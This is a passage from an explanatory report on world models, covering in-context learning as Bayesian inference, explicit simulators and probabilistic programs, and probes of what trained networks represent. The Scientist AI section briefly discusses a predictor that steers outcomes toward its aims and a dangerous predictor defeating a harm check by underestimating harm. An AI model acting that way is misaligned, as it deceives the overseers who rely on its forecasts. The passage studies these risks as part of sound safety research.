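The answer also depends on what counts as "satisfying". Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months on the job, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. To meet that standard in real use before the year ends, a system would have to start work by the end of June. A product that only keeps better notes might meet a looser standard, though Patel would probably still prefer a human editor.

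## The case that frozen networks form models while they run

Most proposals for learning after release would change a system's weights. Some researchers argue that a frozen network can already learn while it runs, because training can produce a learning procedure as well as facts and skills. On this view, the frozen weights hold the procedure, which forms a new model from the data in each new context. That model exists only in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from its input.

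### A fixed rule with a changing estimate

Suppose a system receives pairs of numbers (x, y), where y is roughly w × x for some unknown slope w, and has to predict y for a new x. It always estimates the slope with the same rule:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + 1)

The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) give Σxy = 2 + 8 = 10 and Σx² = 1 + 4 = 5. The estimate is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the prediction at x = 3 is 5.0. Adding the point (3, 3) to the context raises Σxy to 19 and Σx² to 14, so the estimate falls to 19/15, or about 1.27, and the prediction at x = 3 falls to 3.8.

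The rule stayed the same throughout, as the weights of a frozen network do. The slopes 1.67 and 1.27 are small models. Each was formed from a different context and gives an output for any x.

The first two points lie exactly on the line y = 2x, yet the estimate was 1.67. The 1 in the denominator pulls the estimate towards zero, which makes sense only if small slopes were more likely than large ones before any data arrived.

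### Averaging over hypotheses

Bayesian statistics calls such an assumption a prior. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis fits the data, and averages the predictions of all the hypotheses using the new probabilities. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this idea to language models. With a sum in place of their integral, the formula is

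p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over concepts, the hidden patterns that could have produced the text. In one of their examples, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies in the training text often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If the network infers that pattern from the prompt, "Polish" becomes the most likely next word.

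Suppose that in the delivery firm's training data, the bridge was open 90% of the time. Trips across the river took 20 minutes on average when it was open, and 10% of them were late. When it was closed, they took 32 minutes on average, and 90% were late. Without data from today's trips, the best prediction for a crossing is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 32 = 21.2 minutes. After one late trip, the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and the prediction rises to 26 minutes. After a second late trip, the probability that the bridge is closed is 90%, and the prediction is 30.8 minutes.

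The slope rule is also a Bayesian average over all possible slopes. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, give the general version, which for a single slope replaces the 1 with σ²/τ². σ² is the variance of the noise in y, and τ² is the variance of the slopes, which are normally distributed around zero. The 1 therefore means that the two variances are equal. If the variance of the slopes were a hundred times that of the noise, the added term would be 0.01, and the first two points would give a slope of 2.00.

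Training sets the prior because some kinds of task appear in it more often than others. The weights with the lowest average loss over these tasks make the predictions closest to the Bayesian average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as amortised inference, meaning that the network learns a computationally demanding calculation once, in training, and reuses it afterwards without explicitly applying Bayes' rule to a written-down prior.

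Xie and colleagues also had to explain why this works on prompts that look unlike the training text, where a biography would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They proved that the correct concept comes to dominate the network's predictions as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more evidence about the concept than the unusual format obscures. The proof assumes that the network has learned its training distribution perfectly.

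### Networks trained on linear functions

It is hard to tell whether a task is new to a large language model, because its training text may contain something similar. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on numbers alone. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models.

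Each training context used 20 random slopes and a series of inputs, each a list of 20 numbers. Each output was the sum of the input's numbers, each multiplied by its own slope. The network had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it. Training covered 32 million sets of slopes. The loss counted errors at every position in the context, so weights that let the network learn quickly from a few examples scored better. This resembles the two-level search that Dupoux and colleagues propose, with each context corresponding to a very short life.

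Garg and colleagues then froze the network and tested it on new slopes. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine 20 slopes, and 0.0006 after 40. Memory can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million training functions would have given an error of about 0.2. In another run, the network saw only 10,000 sets of slopes in training and still did nearly as well, though the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.5.

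The same method worked for harder functions. On random decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the network's error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees. The comparison favours the network because it was trained only on trees of this kind. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the sign of each input, which is all these trees depend on.

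To find out what such networks compute, Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the spread of the slopes. In every case, the Bayesian version of the slope rule matched the network's predictions best. They also trained separate small networks, called probes, to read quantities out of the activations. The probes could recover the equivalent of Σxy from around the seventh layer and the slopes from around the twelfth, which is the order in which a person would calculate them. This is suggestive, but a probe can find information that the network never uses.

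Later work supports the Bayesian account in settings where researchers can calculate the correct answer. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the average gap between a trained transformer and the exact Bayesian predictor was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. Natural language doesn't allow this check, because nobody knows the true probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that earlier work therefore couldn't distinguish real Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts or memorised templates.

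### Whether the procedure is gradient descent

A more specific proposal came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent is the usual method for training networks. It starts from a guess and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For the slope problem, starting at w = 0 with step size η, the first step gives w = η × Σxy. The prediction for a new input x* is then

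η × Σ (x × x*) × y

Transformers contain attention layers, which compare the current input with earlier ones and add up information from the earlier inputs according to how well each one matches. In a simplified attention layer, the comparison is a multiplication like x × x*, so the layer can compute exactly this sum. It then gives the prediction a linear model would give after one training step, without any change to its own weights.

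Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out weights that make a layer perform a step of gradient descent, then trained a layer on regression problems. The trained weights matched these apart from a difference in scale. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, and their behaviour matched an improved version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

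A single gradient step works only if its size suits the data. With η = 1/6, the first two points give a slope of 1.67, matching the Bayesian estimate. When the third point is added, the same step size gives 19/6, or 3.17, but the Bayesian estimate is 1.27. Similarly, the trained layer's error grew on inputs larger than those in training, as did the error of the gradient step it had learned to imitate.

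It is less clear that large language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments trained networks directly on regression examples, whereas language models train on text. In a network the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the proposed construction would also need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices have far fewer. Gradient descent on a batch of examples also gives the same result whatever their order, while language models often change their answers when the examples are reordered. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

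Sensitivity to order also counts against the simplest Bayesian reading, since Σxy is the same in any order. It is less of a problem for Xie and colleagues, because their theory treats the prompt as continuous text and their own small networks were also sensitive to order.

Some of the evidence that language models use gradient descent in context was weak. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained transformers did as well as trained ones on measures that researchers had used to show the similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent. Even on regression problems, gradient descent is only one of the procedures that networks learn. In experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, networks with one layer came closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to a rule like the one above, and those with eight or more to ordinary least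 squares, which is the same rule without the added term. These findings are consistent with the wider claim that frozen networks can run a learning procedure, even if that procedure is often not gradient descent.

### Forming a new model or retrieving an old one

A network can also adapt to its context by recognising a task from training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two Bayesian predictors. One assumes that every task is one of the training tasks, and the other assumes that tasks come from the wider distribution from which the training tasks were drawn.

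In one experiment, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Suppose there are eight colours and training used only two urns, one with 10% red balls and the other with 30%. A memorising predictor decides which urn fits the draws better, so it never gives red a probability above 30%. A generalising predictor estimates the share of red balls from the draws, as (red balls + 1) / (draws + 8). If eight of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of 9/18, or 50%. By this report's definitions, the memorising predictor applies models formed in training, while the generalising predictor forms a new one.

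Trained networks memorised when training included few tasks and generalised when it included many. With an intermediate number, they often generalised first, then switched to memorising as training continued. A good score on familiar tasks therefore doesn't show which strategy a network uses, and more training can make it worse at new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly by averaging the outputs of the two strategies, with weights that depended on each strategy's loss and complexity.

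For language models, the Bayesian account often sounds more like retrieving a model than forming one. Xie and colleagues write of "selecting" a concept, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes prompts as evoking concepts that the network learned in training. But this distinction matters less when the possible hypotheses form a continuous range. The slope rule assumes a particular family of lines, but it did not contain the value 1.27 beforehand.

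### Models in reasoning text, notes and code

Activations are hard to read, but many systems now also write down intermediate results. Developers train some language models, called reasoning models, to write out long working before they answer. If such a system writes that Σxy is 19, Σx² is 14 and the slope is therefore 1.27, the new model is in the context, where a person can check it and the system can use it in later steps. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may partly compensate when a network encodes structure in its activations but can't use it, although even the best reasoning models tested were unreliable at using such structure.

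Agents act over many steps, so they have more to learn from. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must work out the structure of an unfamiliar codebase from the surrounding code and the results of what it runs. A dispatch agent at the delivery firm could do the same with trip records. It might notice that only trips over the river are late, write a note that the bridge is probably closed, and check the note against the next trip. It could also write a short program that adds the detour to each affected route. The new model would then be a separate part that runs without the network.

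A model that the system writes down is easier to correct than one held in its activations. A dispatcher who knows that the bridge has reopened can delete the note. But the system may ignore the note, or write an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

### Limits that remain

A frozen network's learning procedure depends on the tasks it was trained for. When Garg and colleagues made the inputs three times larger than in training, the error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. An exact least-squares calculation would still have had zero error, so the network had learned a procedure that works like least squares only for inputs within a certain range. The Bayesian account has the same limit, because Xie and colleagues assume that the correct concept is among those the network learned. If training gives a bridge closure a probability of zero, no number of late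 trips can raise it.

Training on many tasks therefore makes some distribution shifts harmless. A network trained on examples of bridges opening and closing can treat a closure as one more context, but it remains vulnerable to kinds of change that its training never included.

Context is also finite, and what a network learns from it is temporary, so each new session starts again from the prior. Notes can carry a model over, but only if they keep the right information. If the system saves only the slope of 1.67, it can't work out how far a third point should move the estimate, because it has no record of how much evidence the estimate was based on. If it saves Σxy = 10 and Σx² = 5, it can add the new point and get exactly 1.27, and these two numbers take up almost no more space after a million points than after two. Mathematics shows what to save for a slope, but Patel's complaint that Claude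 Code's summaries left out the reason for an earlier improvement suggests that choosing what to save is much harder in ordinary work.

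## The case for building the model as a separate part

A frozen network that can write notes and programs may still fail to write them, or fail to use them once they exist. Some researchers therefore want to build the separation into the design, with one component that holds the model and another that applies it.

### Learning a map or learning the routes

Reinforcement learning comes in two forms, and only the model-based form separates forming a model from applying it. A model-free learner learns directly which action to take in each situation by trying actions and repeating those that turn out well. A model-based learner learns a world model, which a planner searches for a good sequence of actions.

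Suppose the delivery firm serves 50 places, 25 on each side of the river. A model-free learner ends up with something like a table of the best route for every ordered pair of places, or 50 × 49 = 2,450 routes. The 1,250 routes across the river (25 × 25 in each direction) all use the same bridge, so they are all wrong when it closes. The firm can find these routes by searching the table for the bridge, but the table contains nothing to help replace them, so drivers have to try other roads, one route at a time.

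A model-based learner stores only the roads between neighbouring places and the time each one takes. The planner finds the shortest time from place i to place j with the rule

T(i, j) = min over neighbours k of [t(i, k) + T(k, j)]

where t(i, k) is the time on the road from i to k, and T(j, j) = 0. Deleting the bridge takes one edit. If there is another bridge further away, the planner then finds the new route for any of the 1,250 trips. The drawback is that it has to search before every trip, while looking up a stored route takes almost no time.

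The firm could get quick answers by using the map to fill in the table beforehand. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a world model can generate experience to train a policy, which may never consult the world model again. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "learning from imagination", and the program Dreamer learns its behaviour this way. But then an edit to the map has no effect until someone recalculates the table, so quick repair needs a planner that consults the model during use, as MuZero's does.

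A separate model may also be unreadable. MuZero's world model predicts only what its search uses, such as rewards and promising moves, and Wang and colleagues warn that models of this type can omit facts that matter for safety. Other world models compress camera images into lists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Several recent designs keep the model readable by writing it in code or plain language.

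### Language models that write simulators

A language model that plays a board game directly often makes illegal moves and looks only a short way ahead. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind in which the language model instead writes a Python program that simulates the game. A conventional search program then uses the simulator to choose moves.

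The system first plays a few games at random and records every step. The language model receives five such records and the rules in plain English, then writes functions that list the legal moves, apply a move, assign rewards and detect the end of the game. Software turns each recorded step into a test. For example, if X took the centre in tic-tac-toe and O replied in a corner, the functions must produce that board and list the seven empty squares as X's legal moves.

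When a test fails, the language model gets the error message and revises the program. The system keeps many versions and usually revises one that already passes most tests or has had few revisions. It stops when a version passes every test or when it reaches its limit on calls to the language model. During a match, the search program runs 1,000 simulations before each move to find which moves tend to lead to good results. If the simulator is correct, more computing time brings play closer to optimal.

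Card games are harder because the planner has to guess what the other players hold. The language model writes a second function, which takes everything one player has seen and proposes a complete history of the game, including the deal. The system replays this history in the simulator and checks whether the player would have seen the same cards and bets. This check shows whether the proposed hands are possible, but not how probable they are. It needs only the player's own observations, so the system can learn a game even if nobody ever reveals the hidden cards.

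In nine of ten games, the method beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. However, the simulators for gin rummy remained faulty. Four of the games were new, so the language model could not have copied their code from its training data.

Here the language model forms the model, a simulator, and the search program applies it. The two steps are also separate in time, because Lehrach and colleagues finished the simulator before the match. They did this for efficiency, but the system could in principle revise the simulator after every move.

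*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the cost of this approach by having smaller language models write the simulators. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that a simulator that is accurate on random games may still not be good enough to play with. This can happen when random play never reaches a rare rule that decides real matches.

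### A small model for each question

Games have fixed rules, but for most everyday questions nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people deal with this by building a small mental model for each new situation. They assume that

P(answer | question, everything the person knows) ≈ P(answer | small model)

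and they built a system that works this way. Suppose someone describes the results of several canoe races and asks which team will win the next one. A language model first translates the results and the question into code, with placeholders for quantities it has not defined yet, such as rowing speed. Next it writes down relevant background in plain words: strength varies between athletes but stays constant, effort changes from race to race, and a team's speed is the average of its members' speeds. It also lists which quantities depend on which.

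The language model then turns all this into a probabilistic program, one that makes random choices. The program draws a strength and an effort for each athlete and calculates who wins. The system generates several candidates for the earlier steps and keeps the one the language model scores highest, but for the final program it keeps the first version that runs.

A standard algorithm then computes the answer without the language model. It runs the program many times, discards every run whose race results differ from the reported ones, and counts how often each outcome occurs in the remaining runs. If Alice's team wins the next race in 700 of 1,000 remaining runs, the answer is 70%.

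This division lets the language model add a variable whenever the description requires one. When a spectator mentioned that a tug-of-war competitor had just had an energy drink, the system wrote a program that multiplied the competitor's pulling strength by 1.3. A model that researchers had written by hand in advance would have had no variable for the energy drink.

Building the model separately also keeps the probabilities consistent. Suppose strong and weak athletes are equally common, and strong ones win 80% of their races while weak ones win 20%. After three wins, the odds that an athlete is strong are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. A loss in the fourth race reduces them to 16 to 1, so the probability falls only from 98% to 94%. Wong and colleagues noticed that language models answering without a program often overreacted to one surprising loss, and sometimes reversed their judgement of who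 was faster.

The system's answers were closer to people's answers than those its language model gave directly, especially when the descriptions included spectators' comments. This is stronger evidence about how people think than about accuracy, since people can be wrong. The language model was Llama 3.1, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better at both answering directly and writing the programs.

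### Scientist AI

Some safety researchers also want a separate model because a system that learns what is true together with what to aim for may start making predictions that help bring about the outcomes it aims for. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would predict the consequences of actions without preferring any outcome.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the original version, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observations and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories, as a Bayesian predictor does. Suppose several deliveries are late, and the world model gives a 70% probability to a closed bridge and 30% to a faulty van. A trip over another bridge has a 90% chance of being on time under the first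 theory and a 40% chance under the second. The inference machine would put the overall chance of an on-time trip at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. A system that kept only the most probable theory would give 90%. The difference matters most when the less likely theory predicts serious harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the design, in which the main division is between predicting and pursuing goals. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. It can answer at once, or it can use an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each step, and the system averages over several explanations. Much of the knowledge is therefore in the Predictor's weights, and people can read only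 what the Explainer puts into words.

That division starts with the training data. If an article claims that a drug is safe, the dataset records only that the article made this claim. Whether the drug is safe is a separate unknown, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. This should make the Predictor less likely to repeat popular claims or to adopt goals that people express in their writing.

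Training then uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Developers may add records of those consequences to the dataset, but only for a later training run. This rule would exclude the health assistant that Silver and Sutton imagined, whose reward comes from the measured effects of its own advice. On this point, Bengio and colleagues agree with those who would freeze the model before it is used.

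If users need the system to act, separate code gets forecasts from the Predictor and chooses actions by written rules that people can audit. Before releasing an answer, this code also obtains the probability p of a specified harm if the answer is released. It withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), would be higher than with no answer by more than a threshold α. For example, if an answer raised the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so the code would withhold the answer if α were 1.

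A dangerous Predictor could defeat this check by underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If the networks that training could start from are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The case for a tiny R is that serious harm would require the Predictor to make matching errors on many questions. The case for a modest C is that nothing in training rewards such errors. These are reasons to expect small values, but they are not measurements of R or C.

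The bound also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, misuse of an honest Predictor, or the safety of agents built on it. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting ordinary text into their dataset format, but no finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. Its example is an agent that proposes to install a software patch.

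### Proofs about a world model

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI aim for stronger assurance. They combine a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Suppose a delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres per second. In its world model, it reacts to an obstacle within half a second and then brakes at 2 m/s² or more. The specification is that it must never hit a person who is standing still and whom its sensors detect at least 3 metres away. The robot covers at most 1 metre before it brakes and 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it always stops with at least a metre to spare. Unlike 3,000 tests without a collision, this calculation covers every case within the assumptions.

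On ice, the robot might brake at only 0.5 m/s² and need 5 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but the world model would be false. The approach therefore lets people judge whether a system is safe by examining whether its world model is accurate, one assumption at a time.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a different objection, proving that any algorithm that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicted. The paper argues that limiting the algorithm to certain agents doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to determine which agents the algorithm works for.

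This rules out a universal safety test, but guaranteed safe AI doesn't need one. If the verifier finds no proof that a system is safe, nobody deploys it. This approach can reject many safe systems, but it never approves an unsafe one as long as the world model is right. The practical difficulty is that developers may not be able to build useful systems that are simple enough to prove safe.

### Learning a hypothesis that people apply

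Earlier, in 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed having people apply the model, an approach he called learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Barnes imagines a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A network trained on them might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. The rule that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog fits the same photographs equally well, and people find it far more plausible. The scheme therefore searches for the written instructions z that maximise

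log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone following them would give photograph x its correct label y. The search compares too many instructions for people to rate them all, so networks that imitate people's judgements estimate both quantities.

Suppose people find the wolf-like description a hundred times more plausible than the snow rule, but the snow rule fits slightly better, giving each correct label a probability of 0.99 rather than 0.95. Over 50 huskies, the data favour the snow rule by a factor of (0.99 / 0.95)⁵⁰, or about 8, so the wolf-like description is still more probable. Over 200 huskies, the factor would be about 3,800, and the snow rule would be more probable. Human judgement therefore helps most when the data only weakly favour one description over the other.

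People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate their labeling on photographs of the same kind. The network doesn't have to generalize across a distribution shift, because people have already applied what was learned from the photographs with snow to the ones with grass. Christiano and Barnes hoped the same method would help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Barnes called it a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

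### What an explicit model may leave out

Supporters of these designs expect faults to be easier to find and fix. A developer who finds that a card-game simulator scores hands wrongly can correct one function and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. Models are also reusable, because the same search program works with any simulator that provides the standard functions. And when a model gives probabilities, its operators can tell a confident answer from a guess. None of the designs fully provides all these benefits. For example, a chess simulator involves no uncertainty, so it gives no probabilities. And if a Predictor has learned something false, developers can't fix it by correcting a single line, because the error is in its weights.

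The main objection is that a compact model can't capture messy domains. Barnes herself thought that writing down everything a vision network has learned about images would take an extremely long text, and that it was unclear how instructions could help anyone understand protein folding. Patel's example of a video editor is similar, because the editor's feel for an audience isn't written down anywhere.

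Wong and colleagues would reply that a small model is enough if it contains whatever matters for the question. Barnes suggests replacing the text with a neural network with labelled parts, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then rely on the ear detector without understanding how it works, and judge only whether ears should count towards the answer. Bengio and colleagues let the Predictor answer directly as well as through explanations, and its statements can be about anything people can describe in language. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the original Scientist AI proposal never defined the scope of its world model, which might therefore include people's social and mental lives.

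These replies are reasonable, but they all still rely on a neural network for the messy part of the work. That network determines what the explicit model contains, and an omission is harder to notice than a mistake. If the language model had left out the effect of energy drinks on performance, the program's probabilities would still have been consistent with one another, and a person reading the code would have found no faulty line.

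## Whether a trained network holds a model it can carry to a new task

How far a network can be trusted outside its training data depends on what it learned during training. It may have learned a model of its domain that also works for other tasks, or a collection of shortcuts that happen to give the right answers, as the network that gave directions in Manhattan apparently did.

### Criteria for a world model

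*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous because researchers use it for learned simulators, video generators and several other things. Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the tic-tac-toe lookup table, propose criteria that researchers can test by looking inside a network.

Suppose a network receives the delivery firm's last few trip times, x, and predicts the next one, y. The input doesn't mention whether the bridge is open, but knowing this state, m, would help. Let z be the network's activations. The network represents the state if there is a simple function g, usually a linear one, for which

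g(z) = m

holds to a good approximation. That alone is weak evidence, because the representation may follow trivially from the data. If every order came with a note about the bridge, an equally simple function could read m directly from x. This problem is common in practice. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some geography, so finding one in a language model doesn't prove that the network worked it out. The representation may also follow trivially from the task, as it would if the firm had trained the network to report whether the bridge was open.

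The network must also use what it represents. Li and colleagues describe a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its activations tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed this activation at one and negative reviews when they fixed it at zero. In the delivery network, switching the activations for the bridge from "open" to "closed" should raise the predicted time for a crossing.

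These criteria cover only the present state of the world, so a network can meet them without being able to predict what an action would change.

The best-known example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on the whole position. In 2022, Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and others trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Richens and Everitt recount in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that researchers could read the board from the network's activations with a linear function. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. But Li and colleagues note that the network also relies on brittle heuristics, so its representation of the board explains only part of its behaviour.

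### Teaching a network something new

Looking inside a network shows what it uses for the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network carries over to a new task. They used an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on certain kinds of function when several fit the data. If a network has learned a world model, then after a few examples of a new task it should settle on functions that depend on the state of that world.

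One of their test worlds is a row of five positions. The network sees a sequence of moves (left, right or stay) that starts at position 1. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, each time starting from the original network, and compared its predictions on other sequences:

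respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

After rescaling, a score of 0 on either measure means the network does no better than an uninformative one, and 1 is perfect. Both measures are necessary because a network that outputs 1 for every sequence is perfectly consistent within each state but doesn't distinguish between states.

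### Orbits without Newton's law

Their main experiment takes its idea from the history of astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses by a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r, and the same law answers many questions that have nothing to do with planets.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions capture all the variation. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions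 for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including

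F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, and none contains both masses. The network probably doesn't compute these formulas, since symbolic regression will return some formula even for predictions that follow no law. But the fine-tuning data were good enough to reveal the law. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true state, symbolic regression recovered Newton's formula from its predictions in all five samples.

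A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the others. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most results were poor. The test used only five solar systems and no fine-tuning, so it is much weaker evidence than the main experiment, and newer systems might do better.

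### Rows of positions and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues compared five types of network on the row of positions and on Othello. One was a transformer, and the other four read a sequence step by step and keep a running memory. After training, the next move that each network gave the highest probability was legal every time on the row and, according to the detailed results, more than 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the probe scores with and without this training.

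| Network | Row: respects state | Row: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
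| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

In the row world, which has only five states, training usually improved both scores, but the transformer still scored well below perfect. In Othello, training made every network worse at telling boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to group states by their legal next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the row all allow the same moves, and so do many pairs of Othello boards. The trained transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

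This simplification is reasonable for a network that only has to produce legal moves. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that changing the board represented in the activations changes the predicted moves, because a network can use a representation for one task even if that representation has lost details another task needs.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to judge which colour had more pieces on the board. The transformer that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It also did better on two other questions about the board, even though the untrained transformer had better probe scores, so the probe doesn't measure everything that helps on a new task. Training on moves seems to have given the transformer partial knowledge of the board, which helps with some tasks but falls short of a full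 model.

### The reply from Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found three features of the orbit network's design that kept it from learning Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins started with unrelated random representations, so the network had to learn from data that they were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear function could recover the coordinates from the representations with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. To work out the force, a network needs distances, which it can't calculate without accurate positions.

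Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to small errors that grow when the network predicts many steps ahead from its own output. When they added random noise to past positions during training, the network learned to tolerate such errors and predicted better than the version with bins.

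But with 100 past positions in its context, the network still learned Kepler's model instead of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues could decode the size and shape of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When they limited the context to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines how motion changes from one moment to the next. For a short time step Δt,

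next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

If a coordinate goes from 10.2 to 10.0, it would next reach 9.8 without any force. If it reaches 9.7 instead, gravity accounts for the extra −0.1. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long track, so it has to compute this correction.

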